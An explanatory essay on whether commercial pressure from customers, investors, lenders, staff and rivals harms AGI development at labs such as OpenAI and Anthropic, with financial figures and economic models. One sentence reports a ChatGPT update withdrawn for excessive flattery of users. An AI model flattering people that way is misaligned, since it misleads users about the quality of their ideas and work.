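# Is Commercial Pressure on AGI Labs Harmful, or a Healthy Discipline?

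## What is commercial pressure on an AGI lab, and what is the disagreement?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. They are frontier labs, meaning companies or institutes that train the most capable AI models. Training those models costs billions of dollars, and the people who fund the labs and buy their products want something in return. Commercial pressure means the demands that customers, investors, lenders, staff who own shares, and rivals place on a lab's decisions. Some people think it pushes AGI development away from the public good. Others think it is ordinary discipline that any business should work under, and they worry more about a lab that cannot.

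Definitions of AGI vary between labs, and even within one. *Not for Private Gain* (Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin et al., 2025), an open letter against OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes the definition in OpenAI's Charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", a description that doesn't mention work. The wording has had financial stakes, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once gave Microsoft no right to AGI technologies. Calling a model AGI would have taken it away from Microsoft, which had put billions into OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft keeps its access through 2032, even to models that an independent panel has verified as AGI. In a study for the AI Now Institute, the writer Brian Merchant argues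 that the term also serves as a pitch to investors, corporate customers and recruits.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who are not party to it. If a lab sells a model that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers, the hospital bears a cost that neither the lab nor its customer had to take into account.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both PBCs. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), Anthropic's stated purpose is to build and look after advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity." The PBC form allows directors to give up some profit for that purpose, but does much less to make them do so. As Hedley and colleagues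 point out, shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance, but the public cannot.

### Five sources of pressure

Customers pay for what works for them now, and they leave labs that are slow or disappointing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first version of Claude for about six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. Amodei thought the delay had "real commercial consequences". Customers can also reward safety, at least when a failure would hurt them. A bank, for example, will pay for a model that does not leak its records, but customers have much less reason to pay to protect strangers.

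Investors supply capital in return for a share of future profits. They reward growth with a higher valuation, which makes the next round of funding cheaper, and they punish a company by selling their shares, refusing to invest more or attaching conditions. OpenAI said in a court filing, quoted by Hedley and colleagues, that some recent investors had insisted on a right to withdraw funding commitments, or to take their money back with interest, if the company failed to simplify its capital structure. Once a company's shares trade publicly, investors can punish it within hours. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School explained that when a safety decision hurts profits, the share price reacts, and investors then have a reason to press the company. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that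 some investors could also value a company's shares at a discount because it is a PBC.

Unlike investors, lenders get back only the loan and the interest however well a lab does, so they care about whether it can pay and have little to gain from a gamble on AGI. They offer lower rates to labs with steady income, and charge more or decline to renew a loan when they doubt a lab's plans. In OpenAI's case, much of this pressure comes through its suppliers. In a January letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited almost $100 billion of borrowing to build data centers for the company. Partners such as Oracle and CoreWeave bore the financial strain of this debt, while OpenAI had comparatively little debt on its own books.

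The staff who run a lab's safety tests can also be its shareholders. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, or about $44 million each on average, NPR reported, and those who were not founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Staff can punish a lab by leaving for a rival whose shares look more promising, and OpenAI gave the difficulty of attracting and keeping people as one reason for wanting a conventional structure. Staff can also leave in protest. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned publicly in September 2026 and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly.

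Rivals put pressure on a lab by tempting away its customers, staff and investors, so a rival's new product makes all the other demands on the lab more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger* (2025) described Altman refocusing the company on improving ChatGPT as Google gained ground. In late 2026 Altman called the contest a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and said it was a bad thing. The hopeful view is that rivals can reward caution by copying it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a "race to the top", in which labs compete on safety, but also concedes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom.

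Commercial pressure can push a lab in different directions at once, because these five groups do not all want the same thing. A lender may want to stop a data center that an investor is eager to build, and an employee may want to stop a release that customers are asking for. None of the five represents people who have bought neither the product nor shares in the lab.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic came to the market

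OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founding announcement described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and reported $1 billion in pledges (OpenAI, 2015). Hedley and colleagues count $130.5 million in donations actually received. By March 2019 the founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, and they set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The company limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. When Altman was asked that spring how the company would make money, he said that nobody there had any idea. As Merchant recounts it, the plan was to build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to make money.

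Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and registered it as a public benefit corporation. It raised $124 million in its first large funding round that May, according to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*.

OpenAI took longer to reach the same legal form. In 2024 it proposed to remove its business from the nonprofit's control, but it met opposition and settled on a different arrangement after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On October 28, 2025, the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's directors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff, former staff and other investors the remaining 47%. All of them now own ordinary stock that rises in proportion to the company's value, so the old limit on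 returns is gone.

In June 2026, both companies filed preliminary papers for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year, citing safety. Anthropic went ahead on November 19, raising $81.3 billion from the offering and another $26 billion from a private sale of shares. The IPO was the biggest on record and left Anthropic worth $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026).

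In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) interpret this history as one in which people who feared corporate AI founded each lab, and market incentives then co-opted it. The dates fit that interpretation, but they fit equally well with one in which $130.5 million of donations could never have paid for frontier research, and OpenAI had to either take investors' money in 2019 or drop out. Merchant doubts that OpenAI was ever the altruistic venture it claimed to be. If it wasn't, market incentives changed its purpose less than Schneier and Sanders suggest.

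### Two arguments

The case for shielding labs runs like this:

1. Many of the costs and benefits of AGI will fall on people who have no dealings with the lab that builds it.
2. Customers, investors, lenders, staff shareholders and rivals respond mainly to what affects themselves.
3. So when the public good and the lab's income pull apart, a lab that depends on those groups will tend to follow the income.
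4. With AGI, some of the resulting mistakes could be catastrophic, and no later payment would repair them.
5. Therefore someone with authority over the lab must be able to put the public first, whatever it costs the shareholders.

OpenAI made a version of this argument about itself in 2023. It wrote that it had capped investors' returns so that it would have no incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. When OpenAI removed the cap, its account changed. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote that the new structure "ensures the company's mission and commercial success advance together." If that were so, the third premise would fail, because the public good and the income would never conflict. But it is hard to see how a corporate form could ensure this, since a PBC's directors have to balance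 two interests precisely because the two can conflict.

The case for discipline starts from the bills:

1. Building AGI uses up huge amounts of capital, computing power and skilled labor, and somebody has to pay for them.
2. When a lab pays out of its sales and its investors' money, the cost of a failed bet stays with people who chose to make it.
3. A lab that cannot pay its way but keeps spending leaves the bill with suppliers, with the suppliers' lenders, and perhaps with taxpayers.
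4. A lab that expects others to pick up the bill has less reason to avoid bad bets.
5. Therefore a lab should win customers and raise money on the same terms as any other company, and should fail if it cannot.

Senator Warren noted that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years when its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, and feared a strategy of "privatizing profits and socializing losses". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believed that any cost of reaching AGI was justified, according to Hetzner (2024). Yet Altman endorses the conclusion of the case for discipline, writing in November 2025 that taxpayers should not rescue companies that "lose in the market" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also ruled out a bailout, reasoning that other labs would take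 a failed one's place, as Storyboard18 reported. The remaining dispute is whether a government would still refuse a bailout if a lab were actually failing. Axios judged OpenAI so central to the AI economy that its trouble could put other companies and investors at significant risk.

Both arguments can be sound at once. Suppose a lab can release a model today or test it for three more months, and waiting would cost it $3 billion in profit. Releasing today adds a 1% chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage, an expected cost of $10 billion, of which the lab would pay a tenth. Counting only its own gains and losses, the lab expects to gain $2 billion by releasing today ($3 billion less $1 billion), while other people lose $9 billion in expectation. Suppose the lab has also borrowed $200 billion for data centers, the revenue never comes, and the government covers half the debt to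 stop the collapse from spreading. The public then loses another $100 billion, even without an accident. Lenders who examined the lab's finances carefully could have prevented the data center loss, but they would have had little reason to ask about the risk of an accident.

The two cases share a complaint, that a lab's decisions harm outsiders, but they concern different harms. In principle, a lab can raise money on ordinary terms while its directors, or a regulator, keep the power to hold back a model. In practice, each aim makes the other harder to achieve. Investors may pay less for shares in a company that can overrule them, and a lab with large debts loses more from a three-month delay. Amodei claims that the effect can run the other way, and said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure and that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our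 resolve to do the right thing."

### What "inherently" adds

Commercial pressure is inherently harmful if it makes AGI development worse in every market, whatever the laws, the owners or the number of competitors. A weaker claim is that it does harm under particular conditions, such as when being first is worth an enormous amount or when labs do not pay for the accidents they cause. Governments and labs can try to change those conditions, but inherent harm could be avoided only by taking AGI development out of the market.

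Few critics defend the sweeping version. Hedley and colleagues, who wanted OpenAI's profit motive kept firmly subordinate, say in a footnote that they do not think it "impossible in principle for a commercial enterprise to build AGI responsibly." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that every emerging technology develops in the direction that makes money, but adds that regulation shapes what the market rewards. Karpf expects the worst outcome from the present arrangement, in which a few unencumbered companies race for market share. Schneier and Sanders come closer to the sweeping claim. They suggest that private, for-profit development may be the wrong model, and they would turn both labs into public agencies.

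People sometimes use "inherently" in a weaker sense, to mean that selling a product always gives a company some reason to cut corners, even where law or conscience outweighs it. That is probably true, but it does little to settle whether commercial pressure is harmful overall. The need to sell also gives the company reasons to avoid waste and fix products that fail, and the question is which effect is larger.

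Judging whether commercial pressure is harmful requires comparing what a lab did with what would have happened otherwise: what the same lab would have done under less pressure, or what a nonprofit or a state project would have done in its place. A list of bad decisions by commercial labs doesn't provide that comparison. OpenAI's early years are a reason not to assume the answer, because the wish to be first evidently doesn't depend on having shareholders. In 2015, before there was a company, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build AI first. OpenAI's Charter was already warning of a race without time for safety precautions when the organization had no shareholders. A state project would have temptations of its own, and Quartz names two, economic growth and military advantage.

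If nonprofits and state projects would have released the same models just as early, then ambition or national rivalry is causing the harm blamed on commercial pressure. If commercial labs do worse, the next question is whether the gap closes where they must pay for accidents or answer to a regulator. If it does, that would suggest commercial pressure is harmful only under certain conditions, while a gap that persists under every set of rules would support the claim that it is inherently harmful. Anthropic's listing offers a rare chance to compare one lab before and after a change in its owners. But its models are also growing more capable over the same months, so the change in shareholders won't be the only difference between earlier and later decisions to delay or release a model.

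## What does it cost society if an AGI lab cannot pay its way?

A company that spends more than it earns usually gets the difference from shareholders or lenders, who hope for a return and stop funding it when the prospects look bad. In *Economics of Shortage* (1980), the Hungarian economist János Kornai described the state-owned firms of socialist Hungary, which could run losses for years because the state kept covering them with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. Managers came to count on the help, so they hoarded materials and started too many projects. Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a firm's expectation that someone will rescue it if it spends more than it earns.

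A budget constraint is soft when managers and lenders expect to be rescued even if the project was a bad bet. A young company can lose money for a decade and still face a hard constraint, provided its investors understand the bet and can refuse to add to it. The expectation of rescue is hard to remove because each rescue can look sensible at the time. Suppose a state has already put 100 into a factory that will be worth 50 once complete, and completing it takes another 30. The 100 is gone either way, so the state is right to spend 30 to get 50. Yet the whole factory costs 130 and is worth only 50, and the manager who proposed it could foresee that the state would finish it. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin modeled this problem formally in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (1995).

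### How a guarantee pays for a bad project

Take a project that costs 100 and has a 10% chance of returning 800. If it fails, it returns nothing. On average it brings in 80, so it loses 20, and nobody spending their own money should want it. The owners put in 20 and borrow the other 80. (Ignore ordinary interest, and count only what lenders charge for risk.)

If the state guarantees the loan, the lenders get their 80 back whatever happens and ask for no premium. When the project succeeds, the owners repay 80 and keep 720. A 10% chance of 720 is worth 72, so the owners gain 52 on average after subtracting the 20 they put in. Taxpayers repay the lenders in nine cases out of ten, at an average cost of 72. The project still loses 20 on average, but its owners now gain from it on average.

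Without the guarantee, the lenders would get nothing nine times out of ten. To break even, they would have to collect 800 in the one good case, which is everything the project earns. The owners would then get nothing back for their 20, so they would never start the project.

This can go wrong even if the state signs nothing. If lenders believe the state will repay them after a failure with probability *p*, they will ask for 800 − 720*p*, and the owners will gain 72*p* − 20 on average, which is positive once *p* passes about 28%. If *p* is 50%, the lenders ask for 440, the owners gain 16 on average and taxpayers lose 36 on average. A government that wants to stop such projects has to convince lenders that it will probably let them lose their money.

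### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

OpenAI and Anthropic both buy computing on a scale few companies have attempted, but their latest accounts look very different. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the two companies' results for the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) described OpenAI's longer-term plans.

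| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, counting pay in shares | about $13.5 billion | $567 million |
| Future spending, mostly on computing | about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030 | about $895.4 billion |
| Status of that spending | forecast in a July presentation | commitments in a November filing |

OpenAI was already losing money in 2025, though sources differ on how much. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives a loss of $21 billion, while Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) gives about $38.5 billion. The smaller figure is roughly $34 billion of spending minus $13 billion of revenue, so the other $17 billion or so in the larger figure must come from items outside that spending.

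OpenAI has since grown quickly but still loses money. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026) reported that revenue rose by about half between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the operating loss, apparently before pay in shares, grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. Its plan depends on revenue tripling in 2027 to about $105 billion. According to *AI太烧钱* ("AI burns too much money", 2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the July presentation projected that the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March 2026 would run out in 2028.

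Investors have started to resist OpenAI's terms. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but by December it was struggling to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026). Dina noted that OpenAI's borrowing is also expensive because the major credit agencies have not rated it. Both facts count against the idea that OpenAI already has a soft budget constraint. Lenders who were sure of a rescue would not charge extra, and a company that could always find money would not have had to lower the valuation it sought.

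Anthropic is closer to paying its way. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and its third-quarter loss included $2 billion of charges for a program that matches employees' donations. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, before its stock market listing brought in more. Its weak point is its $895.4 billion of future commitments, which equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments outside that total. Anthropic can manage this if sales keep growing, but if they stall, it will owe money for computers that it has no use for.

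### When suppliers finance their own customers

Much of the money behind the labs comes from companies that sell to them. OpenAI's forecast of the cash it would burn by 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May 2026 to $278 billion in July, even though its infrastructure plans had grown well beyond the $600 billion target it gave investors in February. Stan explained that this is possible because partners finance much of the construction, so the cash forecast leaves out much of the money at risk.

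A supplier can have good reasons to lend where a bank would refuse. Suppose a chipmaker lends a lab 10, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker 4 to make. The chipmaker has parted with only 4, so it breaks even if it expects to recover 40% of the loan, while a bank lending the same 10 would need to expect all of it back.

The chipmaker reports 10 of sales and 6 of profit from the deal. If investors expect this demand to last and value the company at 25 times its profit, the deal adds 150 to its market value. If the lab then fails, the chipmaker loses 4 and its shareholders lose up to 150. This is the danger of circular financing, in which a supplier funds the purchases that make its own business look strong.

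The chipmaker Nvidia has tried several arrangements of this kind with OpenAI. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI's data centers. By February 2026 Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia when it signed the letter, had called that figure "never a commitment". By July 2026 there were reports of a $250 billion guarantee, according to *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (The News International, 2026). The deal Nvidia signed in August was smaller. *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia guaranteed the value of a group of data centers in Ohio, up to $105 billion, but not OpenAI's rent. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there. The guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and computing orders are under way, according to *Nvidia spells out when its data-center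 loan guarantees apply* (Technopolis News, 2026).

These terms look like those of a fairly careful lender. Nvidia has capped its losses, and another tenant can use the buildings if OpenAI leaves. But Nvidia also gets a customer that cannot buy from Nvidia's competitors for that site, which is a reason to accept a risk that an outside lender would turn down.

Anthropic's suppliers are also at risk. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments include about $161.2 billion of equipment leases tied to the chipmaker Broadcom, which has sought $60 billion of loans to fund the chips. Some of Anthropic's partners also own part of the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that "strategic business partners" are the main holders of one class of its non-voting shares. A partner that sells to Anthropic and owns its shares would lose both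 a customer and an investment if Anthropic failed, so it has a motive to keep the company operating if it struggles. Kornai's rescuer was usually the state, but a large supplier can also rescue a lab until its own lenders stop funding it.

### The argument over a government backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal conference that a government backstop could help finance AI infrastructure. Friar explained that a guarantee would make loans cheaper and let a company borrow more on top of its own money. The guarantee in the example above has both effects. After an outcry, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had made the point unclear.

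Altman went further the next day, writing that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers and that "if we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail". Altman added that other companies would carry on serving customers. Altman made an exception for American chip factories, for which OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees with the government. OpenAI had also asked the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers. That would be a subsidy, but any company that built a data center could get it, whether or not the company later failed, so it wouldn't lead lenders to expect somebody to cover their losses.

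Altman's statement is useful because it makes a later request for help more embarrassing. But a government would make the decision in an emergency, with suppliers and lenders warning of what might collapse next. Governments have changed their minds in that position before. The mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told buyers of their bonds in writing that the US government did not guarantee the bonds. Investors still lent to the companies at low interest rates, and in September 2008 the government took control of both companies and protected the bondholders.

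David Sacks argues that other labs would replace a failed one. That is convincing if one lab fails through its own mistakes, but less so if demand for AI falls across the industry, because the surviving labs would be short of money too, and they depend on many of the same suppliers.

### Costs that reach people outside the industry

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warns of a growing weakness in the financial system. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and judged that stress in one part of the system had become more likely to spread to others. The committee did not forecast a crash. It found the UK financial system resilient and thought that AI investment had supported global growth.

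The Bank of England estimated that the big cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported. That is about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with sound credit ratings. With chipmakers and data-center operators included, the industry borrows more than some large advanced economies, including the UK. Faisal (2026), in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, reported that the cloud companies' total potential exposure is just over $4 trillion. That figure adds leases, purchase commitments and guarantees to existing debt, and most of it may never turn into a loss.

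Society is already bearing some of the costs, without any lab having failed. The Bank's committee thought that AI investment may be raising interest rates around the world by adding to the demand for capital. Data centers have also made memory chips scarce. The market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available memory capacity, according to a December 2026 article in Android Authority. IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026, and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14% each. People who buy cheap phones would suffer most, as IDC forecast about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

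Higher prices are not necessarily a waste. Memory makers receive what phone buyers pay, and savers gain when interest rates rise. If a data center puts a chip to better use than a phone would, society gains overall, even though some people can no longer afford a phone. But a lab with a soft budget constraint, meaning that it counts on a rescue if it cannot pay its bills, can outbid a phone maker for chips that it will never earn enough to pay for, and the chips then go to the worse use.

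Nobody has measured how much of the demand is of that kind. Amazon and Google are profitable companies buying for many customers, but Anthropic alone has promised to spend about $110 billion with each of them. Labs that cannot pay their way are probably responsible for some of the 29%, but not all of it.

### How fixed bills become pressure to release

A lab that commits years in advance to pay for computing gives up some of its freedom to wait. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, many of whom can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's own bills are much less flexible. In a draft of its filing, it listed $518 billion of commitments, about 80% of which it could not cancel or would owe regardless of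 usage. Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

A hypothetical lab earns 120 a year and spends 100 on computing, for a profit of 20. It wants to delay a model for more safety tests, and expects to lose 15% of its revenue to rivals if it does, leaving 102. If it rents computers only as customers use them, its costs also fall by 15%, to 85, and its profit falls by 3, to 17. If it has to pay the full 100 regardless, its profit falls by 18, to 2, so the same delay costs it six times as much.

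Fixed costs also affect how a lab wants to use spare capacity. Once it has paid for its computers, serving another customer costs very little, so the lab gains by cutting prices or opening a product to more people. Using the idle computers to test its models for safety would also cost little, but those tests bring in no revenue to help cover the fixed costs.

A lab can ease the financial pressure it faces. Anthropic has offered discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, and Kahn reported that it had about $10.8 billion of contracted business still to deliver in June 2026. That is little more than 1% of its later total commitments. Its cash offers far more protection, and would let it get through a three-month delay without much trouble. OpenAI is less able to absorb a delay, because it is trying to raise money now and a disappointing quarter could lower its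 share price. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, described pressure on both companies to keep offering better models to justify their valuations.

The incentive is worst for a lab close to failure. If it holds a model back and misses its payments, its shareholders lose everything. If it releases the model, they also lose everything if it causes a disaster, but it might not cause one. A hard budget constraint therefore has a drawback that Kornai's argument leaves out. The threat of failure makes managers careful with money long before a lab is in trouble, but it can also make them reckless about other people's safety once failure is near.

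### Could the spending be worth it anyway?

A good reply to much of this is that investment booms often ruin the investors but leave everyone else better off. Many shareholders lost their savings in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, but the country kept the railways. Telecom companies laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the 1990s, and after the bankruptcies other companies used it to carry internet traffic cheaply.

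The comparison fits some AI spending better than the rest. Buildings and power connections can be useful for decades, but chips go out of date in a few years. Much of a lab's spending leaves no equipment behind. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, about four times the $2.4 billion cost of serving its customers. The lasting product of that research is knowledge, and some of it will reach rivals, which will benefit their customers at the expense of Anthropic's shareholders.

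*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus, uses economy-wide data on productivity and profits from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of the total value of innovations goes to the innovators. Nordhaus put their share at about 2%, with most of the rest going to consumers, mainly through lower prices. If AI is similar, a lab could lose money for its owners and still benefit society greatly. AI customers do seem to be gaining from lower prices. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, and OpenAI also expects to lower some of its prices.

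The earlier project that loses 20 on average would be worth doing if outsiders gained 20 on average, or 200 in the one case in ten where it succeeds. If the owners' 800 were 2% of the total value, outsiders would gain 39,200 from a success. The guarantee would then cost taxpayers 72 on average and bring the public an average benefit of 3,920.

That calculation is generous to the project. Nordhaus's 2% is an average over all the innovation in an economy, including work that investors were happy to fund, so it is a poor guide to the extra project that they turned down. Part of a lab's success may also come from taking customers from another lab, which enriches its owners without creating anything new. And if a rival would have built the same model six months later, the public gains only six months of use. Even then, the benefit could be well above the 20 that the project loses. If the 39,200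 arrived evenly over twenty years, six months would be worth 980, and a 10% chance of that is worth 98.

So the argument from spillovers holds even if the estimated spillovers are cut substantially, but it depends most on the assumption that getting AGI sooner is good. Opening a railway six months early did not make it more dangerous to the whole country. If hurrying AGI makes a catastrophic accident more likely, outsiders bear that risk too, and it could outweigh the benefits of having AGI six months sooner. Someone who thinks AGI is arriving too fast to be safe should treat Nordhaus's figure as a reason to fund safety research, whose benefits also go mostly to outsiders, rather than to help labs spend more.

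The argument is also a weak defense of rescues. If research deserves public money because others benefit from it, the government can pay for it directly through grants or tax credits. A guarantee is worth most to the borrowers most likely to fail, who may not be the ones producing the most useful knowledge.

### Who chose to take the loss?

Suppose OpenAI burns the $278 billion it forecast and never earns it back. If the money came from shareholders who knew the odds, society still loses whatever else the engineers, electricity and chips could have produced. But the shareholders chose to risk the money and bear the loss themselves, and they can stop funding the plan when they no longer believe in it. There seems to be little reason for the public to prevent that bet unless the product endangers other people.

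Lenders and suppliers are in much the same position. They take the risk in exchange for interest or sales, and can refuse the next deal. Taxpayers who fund a bailout have no such choice, nor do workers who lose their jobs because a frightened bank stops lending to their employer. Both groups are hurt after something fails, while the phone buyer pays beforehand.

Pension savers can own shares in AI labs without having judged the labs' plans. Axios expected most institutional investors to "effectively index" the big AI companies, which means buying all of them roughly in proportion to their size. Savers whose pensions follow the index gain if the plans work, so it would be odd to call them victims. But a fund that buys every large company does not sell a lab's shares over a bad decision. The more of a lab's shares such funds hold, the more its discipline depends on the few investors who still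 choose which companies to own.

The split between shares and debt probably matters more than the total. When technology stocks crashed in 2000, most of the losses fell on shareholders, and the American recession that followed was mild. The mortgage losses of 2008 fell on heavily indebted banks and households, and the recession was the worst in decades. Most of the labs' own money has so far come from investors, while their suppliers have done much of the borrowing. According to Dina, OpenAI and Anthropic both now plan to use the debt markets to pay for their growth.

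## Why might ordinary markets be a sound basis for developing AGI?

A lab that lives on its sales leaves fewer bills for other people, but defenders of ordinary business claim more for it than that. They think that having to sell AI makes the AI better. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. By comparing what customers will pay with what a use costs to run, a lab finds out which uses are worthwhile.
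2. Customers try a model in far more situations than the lab's own testers can, and they complain when it fails.
3. A lab that wants to sell to the same people next year loses money if it sells them something unreliable now.
4. Customers who can switch to a rival limit what any one lab can charge or demand.
5. So a lab that only wants to make money will mostly build useful and reliable AI.

Part of the appeal of ordinary markets is that nobody has to trust the lab's good intentions. Nearly every company wants to keep its customers, whether or not it has promised to serve humanity. Voluntary commitments can be dropped, as OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was after six years.

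### What a lab learns from its customers

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could collect what millions of people know about their own needs, but that prices let people act on that knowledge anyway. A lab faces the same problem as the planner, because a general-purpose model can do thousands of jobs and nobody at the lab knows which ones matter most. Suppose checking a tax return and making a funny picture each use $4 of computing. An accountant would pay $10 for the tax check, and someone else would pay $1 for the picture. If the lab charges $5 for each, it does only the tax check, which is the one job worth more than the computing it uses, and it can do this without knowing anything about tax.

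If a lab cuts its price to 50 cents to win customers, it can end up spending $4 to make a picture worth $1. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* described AI use as still partly subsidized, so sales figures probably overstate how much of it is worth the cost. What people will pay also depends on how rich they are. A bank can outbid a rural clinic for computing even if the clinic would do more good with it.

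Customers also find faults in AI products. In February 2023, users discovered that Microsoft's Bing chatbot became hostile in long conversations, and Microsoft soon limited their length. A year later, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after users complained about absurd depictions of historical figures. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use both cases in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) to show that a company's testing can miss even failures that seem obvious in hindsight. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update days after releasing it because users found the chatbot excessively flattering.

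Anybody could see those faults, but others are harder to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss a tool for predicting sepsis that Epic sold to hospitals. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use. Hundreds of hospitals had the tool by the time University of Michigan researchers published that finding in 2021. Doctors see the patients the tool flags but have no easy way to count the ones it misses.

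OpenAI has defended early release by arguing that society should encounter AI's problems while the models are still weak. That is sensible for faults that do limited damage when they first appear, but it doesn't help with faults that cause a disaster the first time, or with dangerous models that a lab uses only internally.

### When is a good name worth protecting?

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) sets out the standard economic model of reputation. It models when a firm will keep its promises about quality if no court can enforce them. A firm "cheats" in the model by selling a poor product at the price of a good one. Customers cannot tell the difference before buying, but they share information, so if a firm cheats one of them, all of them know by the next period and never buy from it again.

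Even with such well-informed customers, a firm will cheat if it sells at the fully competitive price. That price just covers the cost of making a good product, so the firm earns no profit by being honest and loses nothing when its customers leave. To stay honest, it needs a profit margin large enough that losing future sales would outweigh the gain from cheating. If an honest firm earns *H* in every period, a cheating firm earns *C* once, and the interest rate is *r*, honesty is more profitable when *H*/*r* is greater than *C*/(1 + *r*).

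Suppose a lab makes a profit of 10 a year from a well-tested model. If it skipped the tests, it could make 60 this year, but every customer would then leave. At 10% interest, 10 a year forever is worth 100 today, while a single payment of 60 at the end of the year is worth about 55, so the lab does better by testing. Now suppose a price war cuts its yearly profit by 6, whether or not it tests. Testing is then worth 40 and skipping the tests about 49, so the lab does better by skipping them.

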